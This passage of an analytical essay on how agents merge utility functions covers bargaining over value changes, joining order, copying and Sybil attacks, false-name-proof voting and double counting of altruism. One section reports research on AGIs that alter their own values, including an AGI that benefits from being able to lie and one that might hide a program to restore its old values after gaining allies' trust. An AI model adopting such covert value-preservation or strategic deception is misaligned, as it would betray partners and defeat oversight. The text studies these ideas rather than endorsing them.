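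| | Against a flexible agent | Against an agent that insists on $80 |
|---|---|---|
| Flexible agent | $50 | $20 |
| Agent that insists on $80 | $80 | $0 |

Insisting earns more than being flexible when few agents insist, and less when most do. The two earn the same when 60% of agents insist. Everyone then averages $32, compared with $50 if nobody insisted, and 36% of negotiations fail. The ability to change one's values has made every agent worse off, although no single agent can gain by changing again. According to *Coevolution of deception and preferences*, Tore Ellingsen found in 1997 that preferences for aggressive bargaining can survive evolution in a game of this kind.

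Evolution may eventually remove this waste. Dekel and colleagues find that when players can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient. The mixture of flexible and insisting agents is inefficient, and a newcomer could do better by demanding $80 from flexible agents, accepting $20 from insisting ones and splitting evenly with its own kind. It would average $44, while the others would average $32.

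But the newcomer's success would not last either. If its kind took over, an agent that always insisted on $80 would get it from everyone. A population of agents that insisted on exactly half would be harder to exploit, since anyone demanding $80 would get nothing from them. But such a population would have difficulty getting established, because a few of these agents in the original mixture would average only $20. The result is therefore little help to three members who must reach a single agreement and may already have hardened.

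Firms face a similar temptation when they hire managers. Suppose two firms choose how much to produce, production costs nothing, and the price is 1 minus their total output. If both maximise profit, each earns 0.111. If one owner visibly pays its manager a bonus for output, the manager produces more and the rival cuts back. With the best bonus, that owner earns 0.125 before paying the manager, and the rival earns 0.063. If both owners choose their best bonuses, each earns only 0.08. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011) finds that firms competing in this way would all prefer that none of them delegated.

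Delegation can also help people cooperate. *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand* (2026) describes a 1991 result that people can achieve otherwise impossible cooperation by giving their agents publicly observable contracts. The paper itself considers users who choose between a constrained and an unconstrained AI to act for them. If others can see the choice, it may reveal something about the user, but it also works as a commitment whatever the user is like.

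### An AI with reasons to change its utility function

Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström apply this reasoning to an artificial general intelligence (AGI) that can change its own utility function. They expect it to do so mainly when the change would increase utility as measured by its old function, other agents can at least partly observe the change, and their response matters to the AGI. An AGI much more powerful than everyone else would have little reason to change its function, because it wouldn't need their cooperation.

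Miller and colleagues build on an exception Stephen Omohundro made in 2008 to the general rule that AIs will protect their utility functions. An AI might add a desire for revenge, even when revenge would leave it worse off, and reveal this desire to an opponent to deter an attack. Miller and colleagues extend this to promises. Suppose an AGI promises Alice a reward if she helps it. Once she has helped, it has no reason to give her the reward, so she won't help unless she trusts it. If the AGI visibly gives itself a strong dislike of breaking promises, Alice can trust it, and both may gain.

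An AGI would not necessarily want to make itself completely honest. In another of their examples, an AGI defends a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. An attacker leaves a strong castle alone, destroys a weak one, and raids the surrounding fields if it can't tell which it is. An AGI that can't lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever this is true, so silence reveals that the castle is weak. If an untouched castle is worth 100, a raided one 80 and a destroyed one 0, the honest AGI averages 50. An AGI known to be capable of lying gets 80, because the attacker learns nothing from what it says and so raids the fields.

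Changing one's values once can also make later changes dangerous. Suppose an AGI that wants only paperclips allies with one that wants only thumbtacks, and both adopt a utility function that values the two equally. A third, more powerful AGI that loves thumbtacks and hates paperclips then threatens war unless they adopt its values. They agree, because under their shared utility function the extra thumbtacks they could make in peace are worth more than all the paperclips they would lose. The first AGI accepted each change because it looked good by its values at the time, yet it ends up hating paperclips, the only thing it originally wanted.

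The AGI could have prevented this by including in its first change a strong aversion to any later change that would be worse by its original utility function. It might also be tempted to hide a program that would restore its old values once it had won its allies' trust. But its new self would not want to change back, so it would use resources to search for such a program. Its allies would also worry about a hidden program and trust it less. The search and the lost trust reduce the net gain from changing, even if the AGI has no plan to change back.

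Miller and colleagues' most extreme prediction is about AGIs that compete for the resources they need to survive. If the AGIs all have the same technology, if being slightly less competitive is fatal, and if they can't agree to limit the competition, each will give more and more weight to whatever makes others treat it well. Miller and colleagues expect the survivors to give up almost everything else they valued, and perhaps to end up with nearly the same utility function. They acknowledge that an AGI might keep some weight on its original goal if it had protected that goal during earlier changes, and that a mixture of aggressive and passive agents might survive.

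The argument is informal, and the prediction depends heavily on those assumptions. If the AGIs had some resources to spare, they could keep goals that gave them no advantage. They could also all keep more of their original values if they could agree on a limit on changing their values and enforce it. The limit would be hard to enforce if an AGI could reveal a forbidden change to one valuable partner and hide it from everyone else.

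The paper's title refers to the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. Miller and colleagues argue that a more intelligent AGI would understand game theory better and so make different changes to its goals. They present this as a counterexample only to a strong version of the thesis, in which every combination of intelligence and final goal is possible in every environment. Their argument does not rule out an intelligent AGI with strange goals in an environment where nobody else's reaction matters.

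### Pressure to have simpler values

An agent may also change its values because simpler values are easier to combine with those of other agents. Dai has argued that if expected-utility maximisers can merge easily, other agents, including humans, will have an incentive to become expected-utility maximisers too, either to join a winning coalition or to defend themselves against one. Dai worries that they would do so before they understood what their utility functions should be.

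The net-gain calculation is much less useful to an agent that is unsure of its own values, because the agent can compare its old and new values only if it knows what the old ones imply. Someone who is still unsure how much they value freedom, comfort and other people's happiness can see the benefit of joining a coalition now, but may not discover for years what they gave up by settling on fixed weights.

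Ngo at first thought that agents with explicit utility functions would not be competitive enough for this to matter much, but then noticed that companies come close to having one. They try to maximise shareholder value, which helps them raise money and merge. Royal marriages were another example, because two countries could unite more easily when their rulers' fairly simple interests stood in for everything their people wanted. In the future, a dictator might accept a seat on a small council that controlled powerful AI, while a democracy might struggle to agree on giving its current leader so much power.

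He concluded that whether others can understand an agent's goals matters more than whether it maximises expected utility. A neural network could maximise expected utility without anyone being able to find its utility function, which would make it difficult to merge with. Dai has suggested elsewhere that such networks might lose out to others that are almost as intelligent but whose utility functions are easier to separate from the rest of the system.

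Ngo gave Dai three reasons for optimism. The universe contains so many resources that agents can make many deals that benefit everyone. Most existing agents don't want their goals simplified, so they have a strong incentive to coordinate against competition that would force them to simplify. And powerful agents, even those with very simple goals, might agree to devote some resources to the values of their less powerful ancestors, because this would reduce the incentives for conflict between generations.

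The second reason seems the strongest, but agents that want to coordinate may be unable to. The agents that insisted on $80 would also have been better off if they had all agreed to be flexible, yet each would have gained by breaking the agreement. Another participant put little weight on the size of the universe, because someone who values resources linearly still wants as many as possible. The same participant thought that people might not need to simplify their values. They could ask a coalition to keep them alive and return their resources later, which is a simple request even if what they eventually want is complicated. This would give them time to work out their values, but they would have to trust the coalition to return the resources.

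## How the order of joining and the number of copies change the weights

An agent can also gain weight without lying or changing its values. The rules described so far assume that all members join at the same time and that each is a single agent. If members join one at a time, their weights may depend on the order, and an agent that can copy itself may be able to join more than once.

### Joining last

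In 2020, Demski described a coalition that grows by averaging its joint objective with each newcomer's utility function. He pointed out that this gives every agent an incentive to join as late as it can.

Suppose members 1 and 2 of the three-project coalition start without member 3, with the joint objective ½U₁ + ½U₂. When member 3 joins, the coalition averages this objective with U₃:

½(½U₁ + ½U₂) + ½U₃ = ¼U₁ + ¼U₂ + ½U₃

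Member 3 now has twice the weight of each of the others, and the members get 0.41, 0.41 and 0.82. Whoever joins last holds half of the total weight, because each new average halves the weights of the existing members. In a coalition of ten, the last member would hold half and the first two would hold 1/512 each.

This happens because the rule counts the existing coalition as a single agent, however many members it has. Everyone would rather join last, and if they all wait, the coalition never forms. Existing members also have a reason to turn newcomers away. When member 3 joins, the share of effort going to each of projects 1 and 2 falls from a half to a sixth, so members 1 and 2 lose unless the newcomer at least triples the coalition's total effort. With equal weights, each project would get a third, and the total would only have to grow by half for them not to lose.

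### A fresh average for each newcomer

Demski's correction is to count heads. Whenever someone joins, the coalition takes a fresh average of all its members' current utility functions, with a weight of 1/n each in a coalition of n, and every member then adopts the result as its own utility function. After members 1 and 2 merge, both hold M = ½U₁ + ½U₂. When member 3 joins, the new average is

(M + M + U₃)/3 = ⅓U₁ + ⅓U₂ + ⅓U₃

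The weights are equal again because M enters the average twice. The same holds for a coalition of any size. If k members all hold the average of their k original functions, together they contribute the sum of those functions, and the newcomer adds its own, so the order of joining makes no difference to the weights.

The members do have to adopt the average, though. If member 1 secretly keeps U₁ while member 2 converts to M, the next total is U₁ + M + U₃. Member 1's original function then has half of the weight, member 3's has a third, and member 2's has only a sixth, although member 2 is the only one that kept the agreement.

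Demski noticed that the corrected rule also penalises newcomers who have come to care about the coalition before they join. Suppose member 3 has already moved halfway to the coalition's objective, so that its function is ½U₃ + ½M. The new average is

(M + M + ½U₃ + ½M)/3 = ⅚M + ⅙U₃

Member 3's original function has a weight of 1/6, and its project gets 0.27 instead of 0.58. Its original values lose influence twice, first when the member gives some of the weight in its own function to the others' values, and again when the coalition averages that function with theirs. People disagree about whether the coalition owes such a newcomer anything, but an agent that expects to join has a clear reason not to start caring about the members beforehand.

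Without normalisation, member 3 would do better to become hostile to them, just as member 1 gained earlier by coming to dislike the other projects. The table shows what happens if member 3 moves towards or away from M before joining.

| Member 3's change before joining | Its function on entry | Final weight of U₃ | Progress on project 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway to M | ½U₃ + ½M | 1/6 | 0.27 |
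| None | U₃ | 1/3 | 0.58 |
| The same distance away from M | 1½U₃ − ½M | 1/2 | 0.82 |
| Four times that distance away from M | 3U₃ − 2M | 1 | 1.00 |

If member 3 moderately dislikes the coalition's objective, it gains exactly what it would have gained by joining last under the first rule, and a strong enough dislike cancels the other members' preferences.

Normalisation limits these gains, and Demski says the coalition should use some form of it. He doesn't say when the coalition should rescale, but the timing affects the weights. Suppose the coalition rescales every function, including the merged function M, to a variance of 1 just before each average. Members 1 and 2 care about unrelated projects, so an outcome that is very good for one is usually less good for the other. M's standard deviation is therefore only 0.71 times that of U₁ or U₂, and rescaling multiplies M by 1.41. The total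 becomes 1.41U₁ + 1.41U₂ + U₃, which gives weights of 0.37, 0.37 and 0.26.

This rule rewards joining early, whereas the first rewarded joining late. Member 3 now gets only 0.45 because it joined third. Even the best possible lie would raise this only to 0.50, less than the 0.58 it would get with equal weights. In a coalition of a hundred members with unrelated interests, each existing member would have ten times the newcomer's weight.

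The coalition can avoid the problem by rescaling each function only once, when its holder joins, and never rescaling the averages. It could also record the function each member had on entry and always average the recorded functions, so that member 1 would gain nothing by refusing to convert. But this would not help a newcomer whose function had already moved towards the coalition's before they joined.

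### Joining more than once

Giving each member equal weight stops the order of joining from changing the weights, but it gives agents a reason to increase the number of members. If member 3 turns itself into three agents that all care only about project 3, the coalition has five members and U₃ has three fifths of the weight. The outcome is 0.30 for project 1, 0.30 for project 2 and 0.90 for project 3.

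An inspector would find three agents that sincerely want what they claim to want. Copying also avoids the main drawback of self-modification, because the copies still pursue the original values outside the coalition. If every member triples itself, the weights return to a third each, and all of them have spent resources on copies that gained them nothing.

The other rules are vulnerable too. If the coalition averages its objective with each newcomer's, member 3 can join last and then add one copy, raising its total weight to three quarters. Under Nash's bargaining rule, each copy counts as another party, so member 3's gain appears three times in the product. If nobody can achieve anything alone, project 3 gets three fifths of the effort and reaches 0.77.

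Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, object to rules that give all agents an equal say based only on the structure of their preferences, because a digital thermostat might get the same weight as a complex mind. Under such a rule, member 3 would benefit as much from adding a cheap device whose only preference was for progress on project 3 as from adding a full copy of itself.

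In a Sybil attack, one participant uses many identities. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a possible case on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents. Security researchers could identify only about 17,000 people behind more than 1.5 million agents, an average of nearly 90 each. Some of those people may have had harmless reasons for running several agents, but one vote per agent would still have given them more influence than people who ran only one.

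### Voting rules that ignore numbers

In 2004, Makoto Yokoo, Yuko Sakurai and Shigeo Matsubara introduced the term "false-name-proof" for a rule under which no agent ever gains by taking part under additional identities. This is much harder to achieve than strategy-proofness. Wagman and Conitzer (2008) note in *Optimal False-Name-Proof Voting Rules with Costly Voting* that a majority vote between two plans is strategy-proof, but anyone who can vote twice has a reason to do so.

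Suppose a rule for choosing between plans A and B is false-name-proof, never leaves anyone worse off for voting, and treats the two plans alike. If A already has one vote, a second cannot raise A's chance of winning, because the first voter would then gain by casting it under a false name. It cannot lower A's chance either, because a second supporter would then do better not to vote. So further votes for A change nothing, and the same is true of B. A vote of 100 to 1 must therefore have the same effect as a vote of 1 to 1, which gives each plan an even chance of winning.

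The possibilities are hardly better with more plans. Conitzer's *Anonymity-Proof Voting Rules* showed that every rule of this kind picks a plan at random with some fixed probability. Otherwise, it draws two plans at random and chooses the one the agents unanimously prefer, or tosses a coin if they don't agree.

A coalition could give up treating the options alike. Bonifacio and Fioravanti (2025), in *On voting rules satisfying false-name-proofness and participation*, describe an earlier result about choosing a set of projects when a voter's opinion of each project doesn't depend on which others are in the set. The coalition can include a project whenever at least one member votes for it, or only when all of them do. Copies have no effect under either rule, but any one member can add a project against everyone else's wishes under the first rule, or block one under the second.

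A weaker requirement covers only extra votes that repeat the voter's real preference, as when someone keeps reloading a web page and clicking the same option. If voters may rank the options in any order, no rule without an element of chance can meet even this requirement while treating all options alike and never penalising anyone for voting.

A coalition that maximises a weighted sum could similarly ignore how many members share a utility function by counting each distinct function once. Member 3's copies would then add no weight to its utility function. But if ninety-nine people in a town wanted the library and one wanted the clinic, the two projects would have equal weight.

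### Making extra votes expensive

Wagman and Conitzer get a better result by assuming that each vote after the first costs the voter something, such as the trouble of opening another account. Let c be this cost as a fraction of what the voter would gain if the right plan won. If A has a votes and B has b, with at least one vote each and A ahead or tied, their rule chooses A with probability

½ + c(a − b)

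or with certainty if the formula gives more than 1. An extra vote raises a plan's chance by at most c, which is exactly what the vote costs, so nobody gains by casting one. If c is 0.15, A wins 65% of the time with 3 votes to 2, 95% of the time with 5 votes to 2, and always with 100 votes to 1. As the number of voters grows, near ties become rare, and the rule almost always chooses what an honest majority would have chosen.

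The rule fails when voters share the cost. Suppose two people want A, two want B, and A's supporters agree to cast one extra vote each. A's chance rises from 50% to 80%, so each supporter gains 0.30 for a cost of 0.15. Wagman and Conitzer also find the best rule that prevents such deals, but under it each vote must change the odds much less. With 5 votes to 2, A's chance is 66% instead of 95%. If c is 0.1 and each voter has between a one-third and a two-thirds chance of preferring A, the minority's choice would win at least 40% of the time in a very large electorate.

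For software agents, c may be close to zero. *Deliberative Curation* (2026) proposes a system for AI agents that maintain a shared knowledge base, and limits how much influence a new identity can have. It notes that thousands of cheap identities could still outweigh established members together, and recommends limits on creating identities and registration costs for their operators. If c were 0.0001, Wagman and Conitzer's first rule would give a plan that led by 60 votes to 40 only a 50.2% chance of winning. Since c measures the cost relative to the stakes, a fee that deterred copying in a vote on the colour of the library door might be far too small in a vote on the town's budget.

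### Weighting by resources

The coalition could instead base its weights on something that copying doesn't create. If each member's weight equals its share of the effort contributed, member 3 can split into three, but the copies must split its effort too, so their total weight stays the same. *Toward Web 4.0* (2026), a paper on AI agents and blockchains, finds that no current standard guarantees that AI voters are distinct. It makes the related suggestion that proof of distinctness might rest on collateral that an agent puts at risk, or on a statement from its operator.

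This works only if the weights are exactly proportional to resources, but such weights can leave some members worse off in the coalition than outside it. Suppose member 1 contributes half of the effort and members 2 and 3 contribute a quarter each. Weights of 2, 1 and 1 then give projects 2 and 3 only a sixth of the pooled effort each, so if pooling does not increase the total effort, members 2 and 3 would get more from working alone.

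The coalition could fix this by making the weights proportional to the square roots of the contributions, so that each project gets back exactly what its supporter put in. But then a member can gain by splitting. If member 1 becomes three agents, each with a third of its effort, their total weight is 1.73 times what member 1 had, and project 1 gets three quarters of the coalition's effort. Members gain by splitting under any rule where weight grows more slowly than resources, and by merging if it grows faster.

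Proportional weights also give no influence to a member that has nothing to contribute. A coalition formed to pool resources may accept that, but a town deciding how to treat its residents probably shouldn't.

### Weighting by similarity

A coalition could also reduce the weights of members whose utility functions are nearly the same. Berriaud, Wangsutthitham and Wattenhofer (2026) develop such rules for online feeds in *Breaking the Illusion of Artificial Consensus*. If every post has the same chance of appearing, someone who adds 900 versions of a message to a feed of 100 posts gets 90% of the visibility. One of their rules connects posts that lie within a chosen distance of each other and groups those with exactly the same connections. Each group gets an equal share of the visibility, split equally among its posts. In the three-project coalition, member 3's three copies would form one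 group, so each would have a weight of one ninth.

No single distance reliably separates a near copy from an independent post, so the full method averages the results over a range of distances. Berriaud and colleagues prove that this averaging limits the total visibility of a campaign made up of near copies, however many it posts. To get around the limit, the campaign would have to make its messages less alike.

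In a coalition, that may be easy. Suppose member 3 creates three agents whose functions each point 30 degrees away from project 3, in three evenly spaced directions. Every function has length 1. The three new functions are 0.87 apart, compared with 1.41 between members 1 and 2, so a rule might well treat the agents as separate members. But when the coalition adds the three functions, their differences cancel and leave 2.6 times U₃. Project 3 then reaches 0.88, almost as much as the 0.90 it would get from three identical copies under equal weights.

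Similarity weighting makes more sense when the near copies are options rather than members. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, study reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains language models using people's choices between pairs of answers. A standard method ranks answers by their average win rate against the others. Suppose people prefer A to B 60% of the time, A to C 60% of the time and B to C 75% of the time. A comes first, with an average of 60% against B's 57.5%. If the data also include a near copy of C, B's average rises to about 63% and B overtakes A. Procaccia and colleagues propose giving less weight to answers that resemble others, and prove that near copies then have little effect on the result.

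A person loses something they care about when their weight falls, unlike an answer. A rule that gives similar utility functions less weight would reduce the influence of a hundred people who independently want the library as much as that of a hundred copies, because their utility functions are just as similar.

The coalition cannot tell from the utility functions alone which case it is facing. Bara (2026) proves a similar result about beliefs in *Epistemic Sybil Resistance*, showing that no method can always tell from reports alone whether a claim has been independently confirmed or one source has been repeated. In an experiment with reports written by a language model, changing how similar the reports looked changed the number of groups that one method found by 1.4 on average, while quadrupling the number of independent sources changed it by only 0.04. An investigator who recognises a repeated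 report can ignore it, because it adds no evidence. Repeated preferences are harder to discount, because a second person who wants the library still has a claim to be heard even if the first person talked them into wanting it.

### Weighting by origin

If the coalition knows where its members came from, it can treat copies and independent supporters differently. Shulman and Bostrom expect that if people could duplicate themselves, they would change their constitutions to stop whoever could afford the most "voting-clones" from winning elections. One change they suggest is to make the creator share its voting power with its copies. Member 3's three copies would then have a weight of one ninth each. The three tilted agents would also have one ninth each, which would leave member 3 worse off than if it had stayed as one.

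The coalition would need reliable records of who made each agent, and would have to decide how to treat new minds that aren't copies. Bostrom and Shulman argue in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society* (2023) that once someone can mass-produce minds that reliably support any cause, society must either change one-person-one-vote democracy or regulate the creation of such minds. Regulation, perhaps through a quota of permits, would let every existing mind keep a full vote but would limit the freedom to reproduce.

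Weighting by origin instead gives some members less say because of how they came to exist. This seems to conflict with Bostrom and Shulman's proposed principle that two beings with the same abilities and experiences have the same moral status even if they came into existence differently. But they argue that equal status doesn't always require equal treatment, and that limiting the political power of illegally mass-produced copies would reduce the incentive to make them.

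That seems a good reason to limit copies made to win a vote. It is a weaker reason to limit a copy that somebody made years earlier to do a job and that has since come to prefer the library to the river. If the original still prefers the river, their two half votes cancel out, while any two neighbours who agree have two full votes.

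## Members who already care about one another

In the three-project example, each member starts out caring only about its own project. But relatives, friends and long-standing allies usually want one another to do well too, so a coalition that adds up their utility functions counts some people's wishes several times. Newcomers who came to care about a coalition before joining it lost weight in the total as a result, and a member who has always cared about the others can too.

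Demski splits a caring member's utility function into two parts. The member's personal preferences do not refer to anybody else's utility, and the rest is a weighted sum of the other members' utilities. If member i cares equally about all the others, then

Uᵢ = pᵢ + aᵢ × (the sum of the other members' utilities)

Here pᵢ is i's utility from its personal preferences, and aᵢ is how much i cares about each of the others. This weight is zero for a selfish member and negative for a hostile one.

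### Solving the circle

This definition is circular, because we need Bob's utility to work out Alice's and Alice's to work out Bob's. Suppose there are only the two of them, and she cares about him by an amount a while he cares about her by b. Then U_A = p_A + aU_B and U_B = p_B + bU_A. Substituting Bob's equation into Alice's gives

U_A = (p_A + a p_B) / (1 − ab)

If a and b are both 0.5, Alice's utility is 1.33p_A + 0.67p_B, which no longer refers to Bob's utility. Her own pleasure counts for 1.33 instead of 1 because each unit of it raises Bob's utility by 0.5, which raises hers by another 0.25, and so on.

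The formula fails when ab is 1. Demski imagines two lovers, Avery and Briar, who care only about each other, so each one's utility equals the other's. Utilities of 5 and 5 fit this description, but so do −40 and −40. Ray and Vohra (2020), in *Games of Love and Hate*, collect other problematic cases. In one, from the economist David Pearce, each person's utility is the other's plus 1, which is impossible. In another, each person's utility is the square root of the other's, so both utilities could be 0 or both could be 1.

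If a and b are both 2, the only solution is U_A = −(p_A + 2p_B)/3, which is absurd because a dinner that both of them enjoyed would make both of them worse off. Pearce explained this by tracing how each person's loss affects the other. If Alice loses one unit of pleasure, Bob's utility falls by two, which lowers Alice's by another four, and the losses keep growing.

In a group of two, the echoes die away when ab lies between −1 and 1. For larger groups, *Systems of Benevolent Utility Functions* (Bergstrom, 1999) uses the theory of dominant-diagonal matrices. A group meets the dominant-diagonal condition if we can rescale its members' utilities so that the absolute values of the weights each member puts on the others' utilities add up to less than 1.

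Demski mentions a simpler condition, without the rescaling, that also guarantees a unique solution. But it excludes some harmless cases, such as Alice caring about Bob with a weight of 1.5 while he cares about her with a weight of 0.5. These weights depend on the arbitrary scales of the utility functions. Multiplying Bob's utility function by 10 changes her weight to 0.15 and his to 5, but the product of the weights stays at 0.75.

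Heifetz, Minelli and Polemarchakis (2023), in *Affective interdependence and welfare*, say that for two people the dominant-diagonal condition requires a and b each to be smaller than 1. But their definition allows rescaling, so only the product ab matters. They also use a weaker condition, which for two people is just that ab is below 1. This allows Alice to put a weight of 2 on Bob's utility while he puts a weight of −2 on hers. The equations then have a single solution, but repeatedly updating each person's utility in response to the other's does not converge to it.

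### Five siblings

Demski's main example is a family of five siblings: Primus, Secundus, Tertius, Quartus and Quintus. Primus cares about each of the others by 0.2, and the others care about each of their siblings, including Primus, by 0.1. Suppose they form a coalition that maximises the sum of their utility functions.

Let wᵢ be the weight of sibling i's personal preferences in that sum. One unit of pleasure for i adds 1 to i's own utility. It also raises each other sibling j's utility by aⱼ, which spreads through the family exactly as if j had received aⱼ units of personal pleasure. So

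wᵢ = 1 + (the sum of aⱼwⱼ over the other siblings)

Adding aᵢwᵢ to both sides makes the left side (1 + aᵢ)wᵢ and the right side the same for everyone, so each weight is proportional to 1/(1 + aᵢ). Primus's personal preferences get a weight of 1.77, about 8% less than the 1.94 for each other sibling's. The gap arises because his extra affection adds weight to everyone's personal preferences except his own. Demski objects that this punishes altruism, though people disagree about whether it is unfair to Primus.

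Suppose each sibling's personal preference is for progress on their own project, and they divide one unit of effort as in the three-project example. Primus's project gets 17% of the effort, and each of the others gets 21%. Primus would prefer an equal division even after accounting for his affection, because his complete utility function still gives his own project 3.5 times the weight of each of the others. He could get one by pretending to care by only 0.1. If he claimed to care about nobody, his project would get 23%, which he would like even more. The rule therefore gives him an incentive to hide his affection or lose it.

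Normalisation makes Primus's position worse. If the siblings' personal preferences are unrelated and vary equally, his function has a standard deviation of 1.30, compared with 1.14 for each of the others, because he responds more strongly to what happens to his siblings. A coalition that rescales every function to a variance of 1 therefore shrinks his the most, and his is the one that gives his personal preferences the most weight. His shortfall grows to 14%. If two siblings wanted exactly opposite things, affection would instead flatten their functions, and rescaling would enlarge them again.

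### Caring only about personal preferences

Demski suggests another way to interpret affection, in which each sibling cares only about the others' personal preferences:

Uᵢ = pᵢ + aᵢ × (the sum of the other members' p)

This removes the circularity, so every set of numbers has exactly one solution. Avery and Briar, who have no personal preferences, become indifferent to everything. Someone who wants to help a friend no longer automatically wants to help that friend's friends.

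The new definition also changes how the siblings treat Primus. Under the circular definition, Secundus's complete function gives Primus's personal preferences a weight of 0.16 and Tertius's a weight of 0.18. Secundus cares equally about both brothers' utilities, but the weights differ because Primus's utility depends less on his own pleasures and more on everyone else's. Under the new definition, Secundus gives both brothers' personal preferences a weight of 0.1.

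The coalition still gives Primus's personal preferences less weight than Secundus's. Primus's have a weight of 1 in his own function and 0.1 in each of the other four, for a total of 1.4. Secundus's have a weight of 1 in his own function, 0.2 in Primus's and 0.1 in each of the other three, for a total of 1.5.

| What the siblings care about | What the coalition adds up | Primus's weight | Each other sibling's weight | Primus's shortfall |
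|---|---|---|---|---|
| One another's whole utility | Complete functions | 1.77 | 1.94 | 8% |
| One another's whole utility | Complete functions, rescaled to a variance of 1 | 1.43 | 1.66 | 14% |
| One another's personal preferences | Complete functions | 1.40 | 1.50 | 7% |
| One another's personal preferences | Complete functions, rescaled to a variance of 1 | 1.32 | 1.46 | 10% |
| Either | Personal preferences alone | 1 | 1 | None |

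Demski's suggestion makes the siblings fair to Primus when they act individually. To make the coalition fair to him in the same sense, they have to leave affection out of the joint objective and add up only their personal preferences.

### Double counting and laundering

Philosophers have made similar proposals for society as a whole. According to BLTC Research's *Preference*, Ronald Dworkin distinguished in 1977 between personal preferences, about what I do or get, and external preferences, about what other people do or get. He argued that society should ignore external preferences to avoid double counting. Suppose Ann and Bob want the last seat on a coach trip equally, and Carol, who isn't going, wants Ann to have it because she likes her. If we add up everyone's preferences, Ann gets the seat because her wish counts once through her and again through Carol. Dworkin thought this violated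 people's right to equal consideration.

Other philosophers have worried more about malice. Harsanyi wanted to leave out antisocial preferences, such as those that come from sadism or envy. Goodin (2010), in *Laundering preferences*, points out that if we judge outcomes only by the utility they contain, we cannot distinguish between a starving person's gain from being better fed and a sadist's gain from indulging his sadism. Laundering preferences means removing the objectionable ones before adding up the rest.

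In the family, hostility would give Primus a larger advantage over his siblings than selfishness would. If he disliked each of them by 0.2 instead of loving them, his personal preferences would have a weight of 1.41 and theirs would have 1.03. If the coalition laundered only hostile preferences, it would treat him as someone who cared about nobody, and his weight would be 1.57, against 1.43 for each of the others. He would then gain nothing by being hostile instead of selfish, but he would still have 10% more weight than his siblings, who care about one another and about him.

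Double counting can also lead to plain mistakes. *Benefit-Cost in a Benevolent Society* (Bergstrom, 2004) gives an example in which Alice and Bob could rent a larger flat for an extra $250 a month. It has a study, worth $100 a month to Alice, and a lounge, worth $100 a month to Bob. Each would also pay $50 a month for the other to have their room. The benefits seem to add up to $300, which is more than the extra rent.

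But if they split the extra rent, each pays $125 for a room worth $100. Alice loses $25 and counts Bob's loss as another $12.50, and Bob is in the same position. The $300 figure includes Alice's pleasure at Bob's lounge but leaves out her regret at his share of the rent. If they add up only what each room is worth to the person who uses it, they get $200 and correctly turn down the flat.

Adding up complete utility functions would also have given the right answer, because those functions include the regret as well as the pleasure. The total would have been a loss of $75 instead of $50. Counting everything more than once does no harm here because the two care about each other equally. It matters when some members receive more affection than others, as Ann does in the dispute over the seat.

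### What exclusion leaves out

One reply is that people who care about others want the coalition to take this into account. Bergstrom reports that the economist Michael Hanemann defended altruistic valuations as no less legitimate than those made for any other reason. Demski's suggestion faces a similar objection. If I care about what you want, then I also care about your wish for your friends to do well. Demski accepts this objection and says he does not know how to balance it against his concern for altruists like Primus.

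Leaving out affection can even make a coalition reject what all its members want. *A gentle primer on caring, including in strange senses, with applications* describes a rich country of ten million people considering a law that would take $100 from each of them and give $100 to each of ten million poor people abroad. Each recipient gains 100 times as much personal utility as a donor loses. A citizen who cares about each stranger a millionth as much as about themselves would not donate alone, because the gift would be worth only a ten-thousandth as much to them as the $100. But the law helps so many people that the same citizen would gladly pay their share. If every citizen feels this way, they all want the law, but a coalition that counted only their personal preferences would reject it because each of them loses $100.

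The beneficiaries here are outside the coalition, but the same thing can happen within a family. The primer describes two parents who each care about their child as much as about themselves, but not about each other. The child is selfish. A toy would give the child 10 units of personal utility, and paying for it would take 9 from each parent. Counting the child's gain, each parent comes out 1 ahead, so all three want the toy, even though the changes in their personal utilities add up to 10 − 9 − 9 = −8.

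Each parent has weighed the child's gain of 10 units against their own loss of 9, but has ignored the other parent's loss of 9. If each parent cared about the other more than a ninth as much as about themselves, neither would want the toy. With a single loser, the problem could arise only if that person cared about somebody else more than about themselves. Otherwise, the loser's agreement would show that the others gained at least as much as the loser lost.

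If the family refuses to buy the toy in order to avoid double counting, it violates Strong Pareto, the condition that made all the weights positive in Harsanyi's theorem. Adding up the three personal utilities is equivalent to adding the parents' complete utility functions and subtracting the child's, which gives the child a weight of −1.

The siblings avoid this problem. For every sibling's personal preferences to have a weight of 1, each sibling's complete function must have a weight of 1 minus the total affection the others feel for them. This gives Primus 0.6 and each of the others 0.5. These weights are all positive, so the coalition never refuses something they all want. The child's weight is negative because the two parents' affection of 1 each adds up to 2. Heifetz and colleagues use a similar calculation to show when trade between people who care about one another reaches the Pareto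 frontier.

Leaving members' concern for one another out of the joint objective does less harm when they do not share any resources. If each member's personal utility depends only on what that member does, a coalition that counts only personal preferences lets everyone do what suits them best. Ray and Vohra prove that when people affect one another only through love or hate, and the equations linking their utilities have well-behaved solutions, any equilibrium of individual choices is already Pareto optimal. A joint objective therefore could not make any of these members better off without making another worse off.

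The result is different when the members share a cake. Suppose a share x is worth log x to whoever eats it, Alice and Bob care about each other by 0.2, and the coalition gives Alice nine times Bob's weight. If it counts only personal preferences, Alice gets 90% of the cake. Giving Bob another 1% of the cake would lower her personal utility by about 0.011 and raise his by about 0.095. Since she counts a fifth of his gain, or 0.019, both would prefer that she give it to him. This remains true until her share falls to 83%. So the more the members care about one another, the fewer very unequal divisions are on the Pareto frontier, and a coalition that ignores their affection may choose a division that is no longer on it.

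Bergstrom's general result has the same pattern. If the personal benefits of a project add up to more than its cost, the members can always share the cost in a way that makes them all better off, even when their affection for one another is counted. But some projects fail this test even though everyone would accept them.

### Separating the two kinds of preference

A coalition that wants to exclude affection must first identify it, which is fairly easy in some cases. For example, researchers can find out what people would pay for their own safety by asking about a product that protects only the buyer. Bergstrom describes a survey in Greensboro, North Carolina, where people said they would pay about five times as much to reduce a hazard for everyone in the state as for themselves alone. Such answers may exaggerate people's generosity, but they suggest that excluding concern for others could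 completely change a decision.

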